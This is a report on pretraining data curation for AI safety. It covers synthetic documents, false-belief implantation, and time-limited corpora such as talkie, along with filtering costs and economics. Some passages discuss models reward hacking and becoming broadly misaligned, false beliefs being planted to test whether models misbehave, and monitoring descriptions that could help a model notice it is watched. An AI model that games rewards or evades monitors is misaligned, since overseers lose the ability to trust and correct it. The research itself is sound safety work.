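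Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that post-training never demonstrates. After post-training on perfect examples of five rules from the charter, the model followed two others 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the charter documents. A smaller model improved only from 26 to 37 percent. These gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing an AI following them. The setting is artificial, and companies may have better methods than the published ones. But a developer whose post-training data contains even a few examples that reward the wrong motive would be unwise to rely on added documents to outweigh them.

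### Should developers delete discussion of AI risk?

Developers could delete stories about dangerous AI from training data in case those stories make models more dangerous. The main objection is that the model would then be ignorant of the subject. It could not help researchers look for misalignment or explain the risks to a policymaker, and it might not recognise a harmful AI action when it had the chance to take one.

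On a personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on undesirable traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

They do not recommend such removal, because once they had added the documents about aligned AIs, also filtering the corpus lowered the rate of misaligned answers after post-training only from 9 to 7 percent. They consider that too small a gain to justify the effort and the lost text. They do see a case for narrower filtering, for example of detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being watched. The documents they added often show an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it, so the model still learns what the danger is.

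### How documents implant a fact

Changing what a model believes about the world requires more focused text. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) developed a method that trains a model on many documents that all take a chosen fact for granted. They explain that safety researchers could use it, for example, to overwrite hazardous knowledge with incorrect knowledge, or to give a model false beliefs about its situation and see whether it misbehaves when it thinks it has an opportunity.

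Slocum and colleagues used a version of the method on Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. A language model planned different types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then drafted and revised them.
3. They put a marker at the start of each document, which the model did not have to predict, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
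4. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, in the same way as in pretraining.

Variety among the documents mattered. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the original description produced a belief that carried over less well to related tasks.

### How deep do implanted beliefs go?

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in models and compared training on added documents with two simpler methods, a persuasive prompt and a direct edit to the weights that store a fact. The direct edits rarely affected how the models handled related tasks. The prompts did, but the models usually dropped the false claim when challenged.

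Beliefs from synthetic documents were much harder to remove. Telling each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles lowered belief only slightly. Most beliefs also persisted through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Giving a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, more time to think made almost no difference. In one case, it wrote that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F and still answered that 450°F was best. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested a compromise, training a model on synthetic documents so that it would accept facts stated in its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still dropped the beliefs when repeatedly challenged.

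The method's success depended on how plausible the implanted fact was. In a strict test, the researchers searched the model's internal activity for any single signal that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true facts implanted in the same way.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
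| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Such a signal does not prove disbelief, because the probe may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which are more common in synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages. But the obvious errors also did worst in the other tests. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. By this report's definition of belief, it did not fully believe the law, because its answers changed with the task.

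Existing associations also limit how much added documents change a model's behaviour. Models that learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked, can become misaligned in general, apparently because they associate reward hacking with bad behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The documents made models speak favourably of it, but the models still became strongly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling the models during that training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that documents can steer later training predictably when they introduce a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they are meant to replace an existing one.

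### Why false biology did not take hold

EleutherAI hoped synthetic documents would make dangerous knowledge harder to recover. But the false biology papers described earlier gave no clear benefit over filtering, and they often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The team suspects the papers helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

The exam may also have been a poor way to detect implanted beliefs. The filtered models already scored around chance on its harder version, so their scores could not fall much further. And a false belief would lower a score only if it led the model to one of the listed wrong answers.

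Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to support one consistent story about one fact, whereas EleutherAI tried to corrupt a model's knowledge of a whole field with rewritten papers whose errors probably did not form a single story. At 40,000 documents per fact, implanting a thousand false facts would take 40 million documents, so the method is more practical for a few critical facts than for a subject as broad as virology.

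### Is it acceptable to teach a model falsehoods?

A developer who implants a false belief deceives the model, and perhaps its users as well. An honesty test like the one by Ren and colleagues would not detect the deception, because a model that sincerely repeats a planted falsehood does not contradict its own beliefs. A successful implant also affects related answers, which makes the damage hard to contain. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. If the implant fails, training the model to assert what it disbelieves can make it misbehave more widely.

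The practice could also undermine trust between developers and their models. Slocum and colleagues warn that a sufficiently intelligent model that knows about the method could use traces of the training process to infer which facts are false. In their experiments, however, the method still worked on models that knew about it. A future model might conclude more broadly that it should doubt whatever its developers tell it, including true statements about how they will use or monitor it.

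These objections are weakest in a laboratory, where researchers can implant a belief in a test copy of a model and never release it. They are stronger for a public assistant that people consult about medicine or science. Stories about well-behaved AIs fall somewhere in between. A news article about an AI that never existed is false, and a model that learned from such articles that AIs are generally trustworthy might be too lenient when checking another model's work. A developer can avoid much of this problem by labelling fiction as fiction, or by describing truthfully how it wants the model to behave.

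## What happens when the whole corpus is chosen rather than cleaned?

The methods described so far start with a large crawl of the web and change part of it. A developer willing to pay for pretraining from scratch can instead choose which kinds of source to include. Everything else is left out by default, so the developer doesn't have to recognise each bad document there. Researchers have built corpora this way from old books and newspapers, from text that anyone may legally reuse, and from textbooks written by other models.

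Historical text is the most revealing case because it leaves out so much and because we can easily say what the model shouldn't know. A model trained only on text from before 1931 should know nothing about nuclear fission or the United Nations. Telling an ordinary model to behave as if it were 1930 does not have the same effect. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, cites a finding that a model told to ignore what it knows still shows a 52 percent gap to true ignorance.

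### A model that stops in 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose this cutoff because works from before then are in the public domain in the United States. They kept mainly to English because checking the data requires knowing the documents well.

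They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie scores lower than its twin on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. Some of the test questions are about things that didn't exist in 1930, and removing them roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

Unfamiliar wording may also lower the scores of historical models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested talkie on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Talkie scored 49.8 percent, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. They then had a Claude model rewrite questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in 1800s prose. The modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54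 percent, while talkie stayed at about 52 percent. Awkward rewriting may explain part of Qwen's fall.

Scanning errors are another likely cause of the gap. Every text from 1930 was originally on paper, and the software that converts page images into text makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text achieved 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, using the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI systems transcribe old pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts, so the team is building its own transcription system.

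### How later text gets in

Building a historical corpus requires knowing when each text was written, but library catalogues are often wrong about this. A correctly dated book can also contain later material. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface from 1960.

Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier that looks for short word sequences that would be out of place before 1931, but it missed some documents. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

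Luo and colleagues traced similar leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. The catalogue often filed a long-running series under the year it began, so the corpus included a volume about Czecho-Slovakia, founded in 1918, from a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An early version of the model also contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

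The most detailed audit is in *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), which assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Catalogue dates identified none of 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions. Searching for modern words and dates worked better but raised many false alarms. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, a loan issued in 1908 ran until 1968, and a scanning error had turned the year 1289 into 1989. Kocur therefore excluded any document with strong evidence of a later date, such as the word "gestapo" or a modern copyright notice, but acted on weaker clues only when they occurred together with later spelling.

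Some later text still got through, mostly because one library's catalogue classified translations by the period of the original work. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus. In a corpus the size of talkie's, even 0.04 percent would be about 100 million tokens. As in a data void, a small amount of later text may have a disproportionate effect, because the rest of the corpus contains nothing about later events.

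### Testing for leaks

To look for leaks, Levine and colleagues measured how well Talkie predicted descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from different years, taken from a *New York Times* feature. It predicted events after 1930 less well, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s. This shows that the cutoff had an effect, but an average over thousands of events can hide a few that leaked into the training data.

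Luo and colleagues instead asked models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. A modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information that the question hadn't supplied.

| Model | Cutoff | Knew something about events before the cutoff | Knew something about events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before post-training | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
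| TypewriterLM, chat version with most training examples | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on texts from London, shows no leakage, but it can also answer almost no questions about its own period. A leakage score is informative only for a model that can answer questions about events before its cutoff. Talkie's chat version leaked on 0.9 percent of events after its cutoff, or about nine of 1,025. When the judge also required the correct year, none of the model's answers counted as a leak. Luo and colleagues note that their test can't detect social values from after the cutoff.

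### What a modern judge brings back

Modern ideas could also enter when the team turned talkie into a chat assistant, because ordinary post-training data would have taught it modern facts and manners. The team therefore started with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old reference books, which gave the model a basic ability to converse.

Two further stages relied on modern models. First, the team had talkie answer artificial prompts and used preference tuning to steer it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher. Claude's average rating for how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The team then fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

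A judge can make a model more modern without giving it any new facts. If Claude gives higher ratings to answers arranged as lists, talkie will produce more lists, and the 7-billion-parameter version did write in listicles after this training. Claude might also give a low rating to a view that was common in 1920, which could make that view rarer in talkie's answers even though the old text still supports it. In *Introducing talkie*, the software developer and writer Willison (2026) distinguishes the base model, which he thinks comes entirely from out-of-copyright text, from the chat version, which modern models helped to make. Researchers studying what a model learns from the old text should examine both versions.

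Some post-training methods are stricter. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a modern model to screen ordinary fine-tuning examples and drops the minority that contain time-sensitive facts. Luo and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because modern wording and attitudes remain. They limited each answer in their training data to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". The resulting models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that a modern model wrote without this restriction. However, a modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

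### Old errors in place of new ones

A cutoff date keeps the errors of the period in the corpus but removes the later research that corrected them. Many educated people in the 1920s took eugenics seriously, for example, and a corpus that ends in 1930 contains their arguments without most of the evidence and experience that discredited them. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training does little to favour the truth over an error that the corpus repeats consistently.

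Talkie's predictions resemble those of its sources. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, it called sound films overrated and predicted that they would never replace silent ones. The Decoder reports that it considered a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", although it also listed places where a conflict might start. Futurism describes another user's test in which it predicted a world war in 1936. Because these answers about war conflict, a single answer is poor evidence of what talkie believes.

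Talkie's answers also don't represent 1930 in particular. One answer was that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days by 2026, but liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about half that time by 1930. The corpus includes much older text, and the cutoff doesn't teach the model which ideas belong to which decade. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, finds talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade.

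The model also fails to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Duvenaud says that, as far as the team can tell, the model can't work out its own cutoff date. When Willison asked it for an SVG (a modern image format) of a pelican riding a bicycle, it replied that such an image "was generated in 1860" and described it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave similarly fluent false answers about medicine.

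Prejudice remains too. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can produce offensive output, and Kocur reports that the Polish models make antisemitic statements. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict how a model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Half predicted talkie's judgments and half predicted a modern model's. Before and after, they rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 in the talkie group, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the other group. Dealing with talkie evidently changed how people saw the past. Yakura and colleagues caution that the results don't establish what people of the time believed, since the surviving written record is partial and uneven.

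The cutoff is more useful against dangerous knowledge, because it excludes most of what people now know about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and computer hacking. Some dangerous knowledge would remain, since text from the 1920s discusses the poison gases of the First World War. A model might also work out some of what is missing. Levine and colleagues showed historical models a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after their cutoff, and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a standard coding test. The models solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. They did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with scale.

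The supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think is enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

### Text that anyone may reuse

A developer can choose text by its legal status instead of its age. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents and old books. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on this text, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size.

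This choice removes most commercial journalism, recent novels and ordinary web pages, and probably much spam and abuse too. Science, law and code make up a larger share of what remains. But a licence has no bearing on whether a text is true or safe. Many virology papers are open access, so such a corpus could contain proportionately more dual-use biology than a web crawl, and a developer would still have to filter it. Licence records can also be as unreliable as dates, because people sometimes repost copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant.

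### Textbooks written by models

Microsoft not only selected training data for its phi models but also generated much of it. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 7 billion tokens. Most of the tokens came from carefully selected code on the web, and roughly 1 billion came from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved about half of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, more than many larger models of the time. For its successor, phi-1.5, the developers added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on general subjects, and they credited the absence of web data with making the model's output less toxic.

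Later developers, including Maini and colleagues, mostly combined synthetic text with other sources. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining mix that was 40 percent synthetic. It reports that models trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests of factual knowledge and made up more answers.

Commissioned text gives a developer the most control over subject matter, because a subject that nobody requests will mostly stay out. A developer can also generate as much of it as the budget allows, though more text does not necessarily add much new information. The textbooks may teach false beliefs, because they can reproduce the writing model's mistakes. The model could repeat an error in thousands of books, whereas a human author's might appear in only one. If all of those books state the error in the same confident tone, little in the corpus may contradict it.

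## What does curation cost, and who is able to do it?

Developers can measure the effect of most curation methods only by training a model on the curated data. For a company that is going to train a model anyway, the filter is the only added cost. A university or non-profit group testing a filter also has to pay to train a model on the filtered text, and usually a second one on the unfiltered text for comparison.

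### The price of one filtering run

EleutherAI published its costs in enough detail to separate the two. Its full filter, with the keyword list and the classifier at work in both pretraining and midtraining, took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate for training a language model is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 6.86 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens would take an estimated 2.3 × 10²² operations. It actually took 3.1 × 10²², mainly because the team saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. Filtering added 0.83 percent to the operations in one training run.

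Converting this to dollars requires an hourly price for an H100, the Nvidia processor the team used. On 10 October 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 an hour at the cloud companies Lambda and Runpod. Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid time and $6.88 on demand. The table uses $4, which Maiwald and colleagues also assumed.

| | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
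|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 2,880 | $11,500 |
| Training one model, standard estimate | 2.3 × 10²² | 11,300 | $45,000 |
| Training one model, as it happened | 3.1 × 10²² | 15,632 | $62,500 |

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. That is 18 percent of the processor hours used for training, although filtering needed only 0.83 percent as much arithmetic. Each processor did less than a twentieth as much arithmetic per second during filtering as during training. EleutherAI does not explain the gap, but a small classifier can easily leave a large processor waiting for data. A better-organised run could probably reduce the hours. Until then, a developer who plans from the 0.83 percent figure will set aside much too little processor time.

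Even at Amazon's on-demand price, the filtering would cost only about $20,000. The Strong Filter, which deletes text by keyword alone and worked about as well, needs almost no processor time to scan a corpus.

### Why the share falls as models grow

About 70 percent of the filter's operations went into building the classifier, mostly to have Llama models prepare its training examples. The developer pays this once. The remaining 30 percent went into scanning the corpus, at roughly 140 million operations for each token in it. If B is the cost of building the classifier and s is the cost of scanning per token, then

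filtering share = (B + s × tokens) / (6 × parameters × tokens).

A larger corpus raises the scanning and training costs in the same proportion, so it doesn't increase the share and only spreads B over more text. The number of parameters appears only in the denominator, so once B is negligible, doubling the model's size halves the share.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives figures for a much larger model, Beam, which is the first open-weight model from the company Reflection. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller number determines how much compute training takes. The table applies the standard estimate to both models as if Reflection had used EleutherAI's filter, which it did not.

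| | EleutherAI's model | A model like Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 6.86 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 550 billion | 23.8 trillion |
| Operations to train | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations to build the classifier | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations to scan the corpus | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²¹ |
| Filtering share | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The fall is smaller in processor time. If filtering remained as inefficient as it was for EleutherAI, scanning 23.8 trillion tokens would take about 125,000 H100-hours and cost $500,000. Pretraining at EleutherAI's efficiency would cost about $9 million, so filtering's share would be 5 percent instead of 18. Both estimates are rough, because models with Beam's design often train less efficiently and developers usually scan more text than they keep.

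Filtering takes so little compute partly because the classifier is small and reads only the documents the keyword list has flagged. A 70-billion-parameter model reading every token would need more than three times as many operations as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is why Chen and colleagues did not run Claude over their whole corpus. Rathi and Radford's token classifier has only 224 million parameters but has to read everything, which would add about 1 percent to training compute at EleutherAI's scale.

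Rewriting text takes more compute than deleting it because a model has to generate every new word. Maini and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write about 100 billion tokens. Generating them would take at least 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, six times the compute for all of EleutherAI's filtering, not counting the operations needed to read the original text.

### What the compute figure leaves out

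For labels, EleutherAI started from expert-selected papers that another group had already paid for. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, over 17 times as much as the filtering run, although that sum also covered subjects other than biology. A developer who wants to filter chemical or nuclear knowledge may have to pay for new labels. Labels written by a language model are much cheaper, but Chen and colleagues found them less reliable on real documents.

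A developer who deletes 8 or 9 percent of a web corpus loses little if there is more web text to replace it. Specialised text is harder to replace. A developer who removes thousands of virology papers as a precaution, for example, can't collect another set on the same subjects.

Each time developers change a filter's threshold, they have to train another model to see the effect. The checkpoints that EleutherAI released come from four pretraining runs and at least six midtraining runs. At EleutherAI's reported training speed, these runs would take about 65,000 H100-hours, or $260,000 at $4 an hour. The contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. Test runs and restarts may account for some of the difference, or the team may have paid more per hour. The contract was about 40 times the estimated cost of the filtering run.

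A company could skip the comparison and just train on filtered text. It would save most of this money but wouldn't know what effect the filter had. A low biology score could come from the filter or from a corpus that never had much biology in it.

**Evaluation.** EleutherAI ran its main tests, including the retraining attacks, on 11 models. Testing a finished product takes more work. For its biology assessment, Reflection ran each automated benchmark three times on Beam and on 12 other open-weight models. One exam has 200 questions that specialists with doctorates wrote and reviewed, and some other tests need simulated working environments with specialised tools. Unlike the classifier, these tests are a recurring cost, because developers have to repeat them for every new model and need new exams when the old ones become too easy.

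### Who can afford to train the models?

In Goldman's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), a Fortune newsletter, EleutherAI's executive director Stella Biderman says public research on filtering is rare because most academic and non-profit groups don't have the money or the time. At the prices above, a well-funded university laboratory could train one model the size of EleutherAI's, but a proper comparison needs several, and the cost rises steeply with size. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, so the minimum amount of text grows in proportion to the model's size. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that minimum would cost about $1.6 million, and training both a filtered and an unfiltered version would cost about $3.2 million.

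Limited access to compute has slowed work on one of the most important open questions, whether filtering still works in large models. EleutherAI's Kyle O'Brien wrote in 2026 that his group and Geodesic Research had wanted to study this but were waiting for compute, and that he hoped to begin in the second half of the year. Even with Anthropic's collaboration, Roland and colleagues have since studied models no larger than 5 billion parameters.

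H100s cost 35 percent more to rent than in January, according to Ornn data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so a grant of fixed size would buy about a quarter less time than at the start of the year. The Russian news article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports an even larger rise in figures from another data firm, Silicon Data, from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. Both levels are below the list prices that IntuitionLabs found, so a buyer who can shop around may pay less than the estimates here.

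According to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*, the biggest cloud companies and AI laboratories sign deals worth tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, on terms that thousands of smaller firms can't get. Many buyers go through informal brokers who advertise spare capacity on messaging apps. A research group that needs 128 connected processors for five days, as EleutherAI did for each training run, may struggle to find them at a good price even when it has the money.

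LawZero faces the same problem on a larger scale with Scientist AI. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Yoshua Bengio argued that his method need not cost more than ordinary training and can reuse most existing techniques and data. But LawZero had raised only about $35 million and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Training a frontier model from scratch would cost billions.

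On the estimate above, $35 million would cover almost four pretraining runs of Beam's size if LawZero spent nothing on staff. But Reflection also trained Beam with reinforcement learning, using 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for four weeks, or about 7 million processor-hours if they ran throughout. At $5.50 an hour, roughly the August price of the older B200, that would cost about $39 million, more than the entire $35 million.

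Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies could afford to try a different method, but that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the current one. If he is right, cheaper filters won't do much to change what those companies choose to test. This explanation is convenient for Bengio because the companies have not adopted his own method, and he acknowledged that he had not yet published the method's mathematics.

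### Access to labels and text

A group with enough compute still needs examples of what to remove, and the most useful examples are those their owners have most reason to restrict. Researchers must register or apply for access to the WMDP benchmark's papers on biological risk, even though these contain only proxy knowledge. The benchmark's creators also did not disclose their keyword list or which paper each question came from. EleutherAI therefore had to build its own list, and it couldn't keep the benchmark's source papers out of the examples it used to design its filter. Excluding those papers would have made the test more independent.

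Getting fresh web text has become harder too. Many website owners now ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, and some charge for access. This favours companies that can buy licences or that collected their copies years ago. Smaller groups mostly rely on existing public collections. EleutherAI, for example, pretrained on DCLM, an English-language web corpus that its creators had filtered for quality and the company Zyphra had deduplicated. An old corpus works as well as a new one for a controlled experiment, but it would be out of date for a developer building a product.

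### Why is there no standard filtered web corpus?

Many developers start from the same public crawls, so it seems efficient for one group to remove or label the dangerous text and share the result. Everyone else would then pay almost nothing for scanning. Developers already share data filtered for quality, as DCLM shows, but no version of the web with dangerous technical knowledge removed appears to be in general use.

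One obstacle to sharing a filtered corpus is that it could expose the documents it leaves out. Suppose a public crawl has 400 million documents and a group releases a filtered copy with 370 million. Anyone who has both can compare them and recover the 30 million that the filter flagged. Most would be harmless, since these filters produce many false positives, but the set would still contain a much higher proportion of dangerous text than the original crawl. Publishing labels creates the same problem, because they identify the flagged pages.

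Sharing the classifier instead of the corpus still carries some risk, because its scores can be used to rank documents by how dangerous they seem. EleutherAI's team used them that way to choose the 80,000 removed documents for one of its attacks. EleutherAI withheld the text it had removed, but a capable group could probably reconstruct much of it, because the filtering code and the original web corpus are public.

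It is unclear how much harm this would do. The documents are already online, and some people who want them could find them with a search engine. A filter that works well calls for more caution, because it would save an attacker more searching. One compromise would be to share a corpus or classifier only with vetted developers, much as WMDP's creators do with their papers. That would help small laboratories but leave out anonymous developers, whose models might most need filtering.

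Developers also want to remove different things. A hospital might want a model with detailed knowledge of infectious disease, while a company selling a children's tutor would not need it. Whoever maintains a shared corpus would have to choose one filtering threshold for everyone or release several versions.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI is one of the few large companies to have described its filtering. According to Goldman's quotation from the model card for gpt-oss, an open-weight release of August 2025, OpenAI removed harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the filters it had made for GPT-4o against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. This fits the cost estimate above, in which building the classifier is the larger expense for a small model and later models can reuse it. The quoted passage doesn't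 give the share of text removed, the accuracy of the filters or a comparison with an unfiltered model.

Biderman told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. She said of thorough filtering, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." Anthropic published Chen and colleagues' experiment the same month, but it described a research project, not the training data for a particular Claude model.

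She also rejects the idea that training datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. EleutherAI's experience supports the narrower claim that a small team can search such a dataset. Filtering its pretraining corpus of about 410 million documents took less than two days. But finding the documents that match a list of terms is easier than knowing everything a model could learn from the corpus.

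Reflection's disclosure is more recent but shows a similar imbalance. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* names the broad categories that its pretraining filters target but gives no figures for how much text the company removed. The report describes post-training in far more detail, covering the source of the training examples, the ratio of harmless to harmful requests and the rules another model used to judge the answers. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

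Part of the reason may be how Reflection assesses risk. It rates Beam's effect on biological weapons and three other kinds of risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds no material danger relative to comparable open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, since an attacker can already download the others. But if every developer used it, nobody would have much reason to filter first, because each unfiltered model makes the next one look less risky by comparison.

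Outsiders can test some of this when a model's weights are open, by giving it biology exams and trying to retrain it. A low score would be ambiguous, because a filter, a shortage of scientific text or a tendency to refuse could each produce one. Retraining helps to rule out refusal, but telling the other two apart requires the training corpus or an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and companies rarely publish either. If the model is closed, outsiders can usually see only its answers. Reflection brought in outside testers, Gray Swan and Irregular, but they examined the finished model's behavior, including how well it resists manipulation and what it can do in cyberattacks. An outside auditor could also inspect the training corpus without publishing it, which would address both the company's secrecy and the danger of exposing the removed text.

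### What open releases and public compute have made possible

EleutherAI's experiments depended on resources that other groups gave away. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors the team used to develop its filters. The retraining attacks ran on Isambard, a cluster maintained by a group of British universities and the Met Office. Other groups also provided the corpus, the WMDP papers, the classifier's base model and the Llama models at no charge. Without them, the team would have faced substantial further costs on top of its $476,000 compute contract.

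The team then released 18 models of its own. Some were trained on unfiltered data, others on data filtered to different degrees, and several combine filtering with circuit breaking or training on deliberately false biology papers. Most come with intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can follow how a model's knowledge develops during training. If computing time costs $4 an hour, another group saves about $62,500 in pretraining by downloading one finished model, and testing or retraining it costs a small fraction of that.

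Tice and colleagues used one of these models as their baseline, which left them more compute for the models they had to train themselves. EleutherAI could also attack Maini and colleagues' models without training them. Biderman said the project was meant to let more people improve on it.

Any study that builds on EleutherAI's shared models has their limits, including their small size, their proxy papers and their definition of dangerous biology. Using public compute to train a few matched pairs of larger models, filtered for different subjects by teams with different experts, could do more good than using it to run many more tests on the existing ones.

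## Does a specially trained model pay as a product?

A research group can justify training a filtered model by what it learns, but a company has to recover the money from customers. If the company filters the only model it makes, the extra cost is small, and the main commercial risk is losing customers who want the missing knowledge. Selling a filtered model alongside an ordinary one is harder because the company pays for a second round of training and testing, sells the result to only part of its market, and has to repeat the work as general models improve.

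### The break-even calculation

A separate version pays for itself if

buyers × extra yearly margin per buyer × years of useful life > added fixed cost.

The fixed cost is what the company spends regardless of how many customers it has, mostly on training, labels and evaluation. The margin is what a customer pays minus the cost of serving that customer, including any background checks.

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a new model for hospitals at an added fixed cost of $12 million. If 200 hospitals each bring in an extra $40,000 a year, the company earns $8 million a year and breaks even after 18 months. If a better general model takes those customers after six months, the company will have earned $4 million and lost $8 million overall. The table compares this with a company that spends $2 million on further training for a model it already has.

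| Invented example | New model from scratch | Existing model trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Added fixed cost | $12 million | $2 million |
| Time for 200 buyers to cover it | 18 months | 3 months |
| Buyers needed if the model sells for only 6 months | 600 | 100 |

The calculation should count only money the company would not have earned anyway. If half of the 200 hospitals would otherwise have bought the company's general model, at a margin of $30,000, each of those 100 adds only $10,000. The yearly gain then falls from $8 million to $5 million, and the new model takes 29 months to break even.

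### How long does a model stay competitive?

The model's useful life is probably the hardest number to estimate, and recent releases suggest that it is short. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale on 23 October. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model costs a third less, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A company that had built a product on K3 would have faced a better and cheaper competitor within months.

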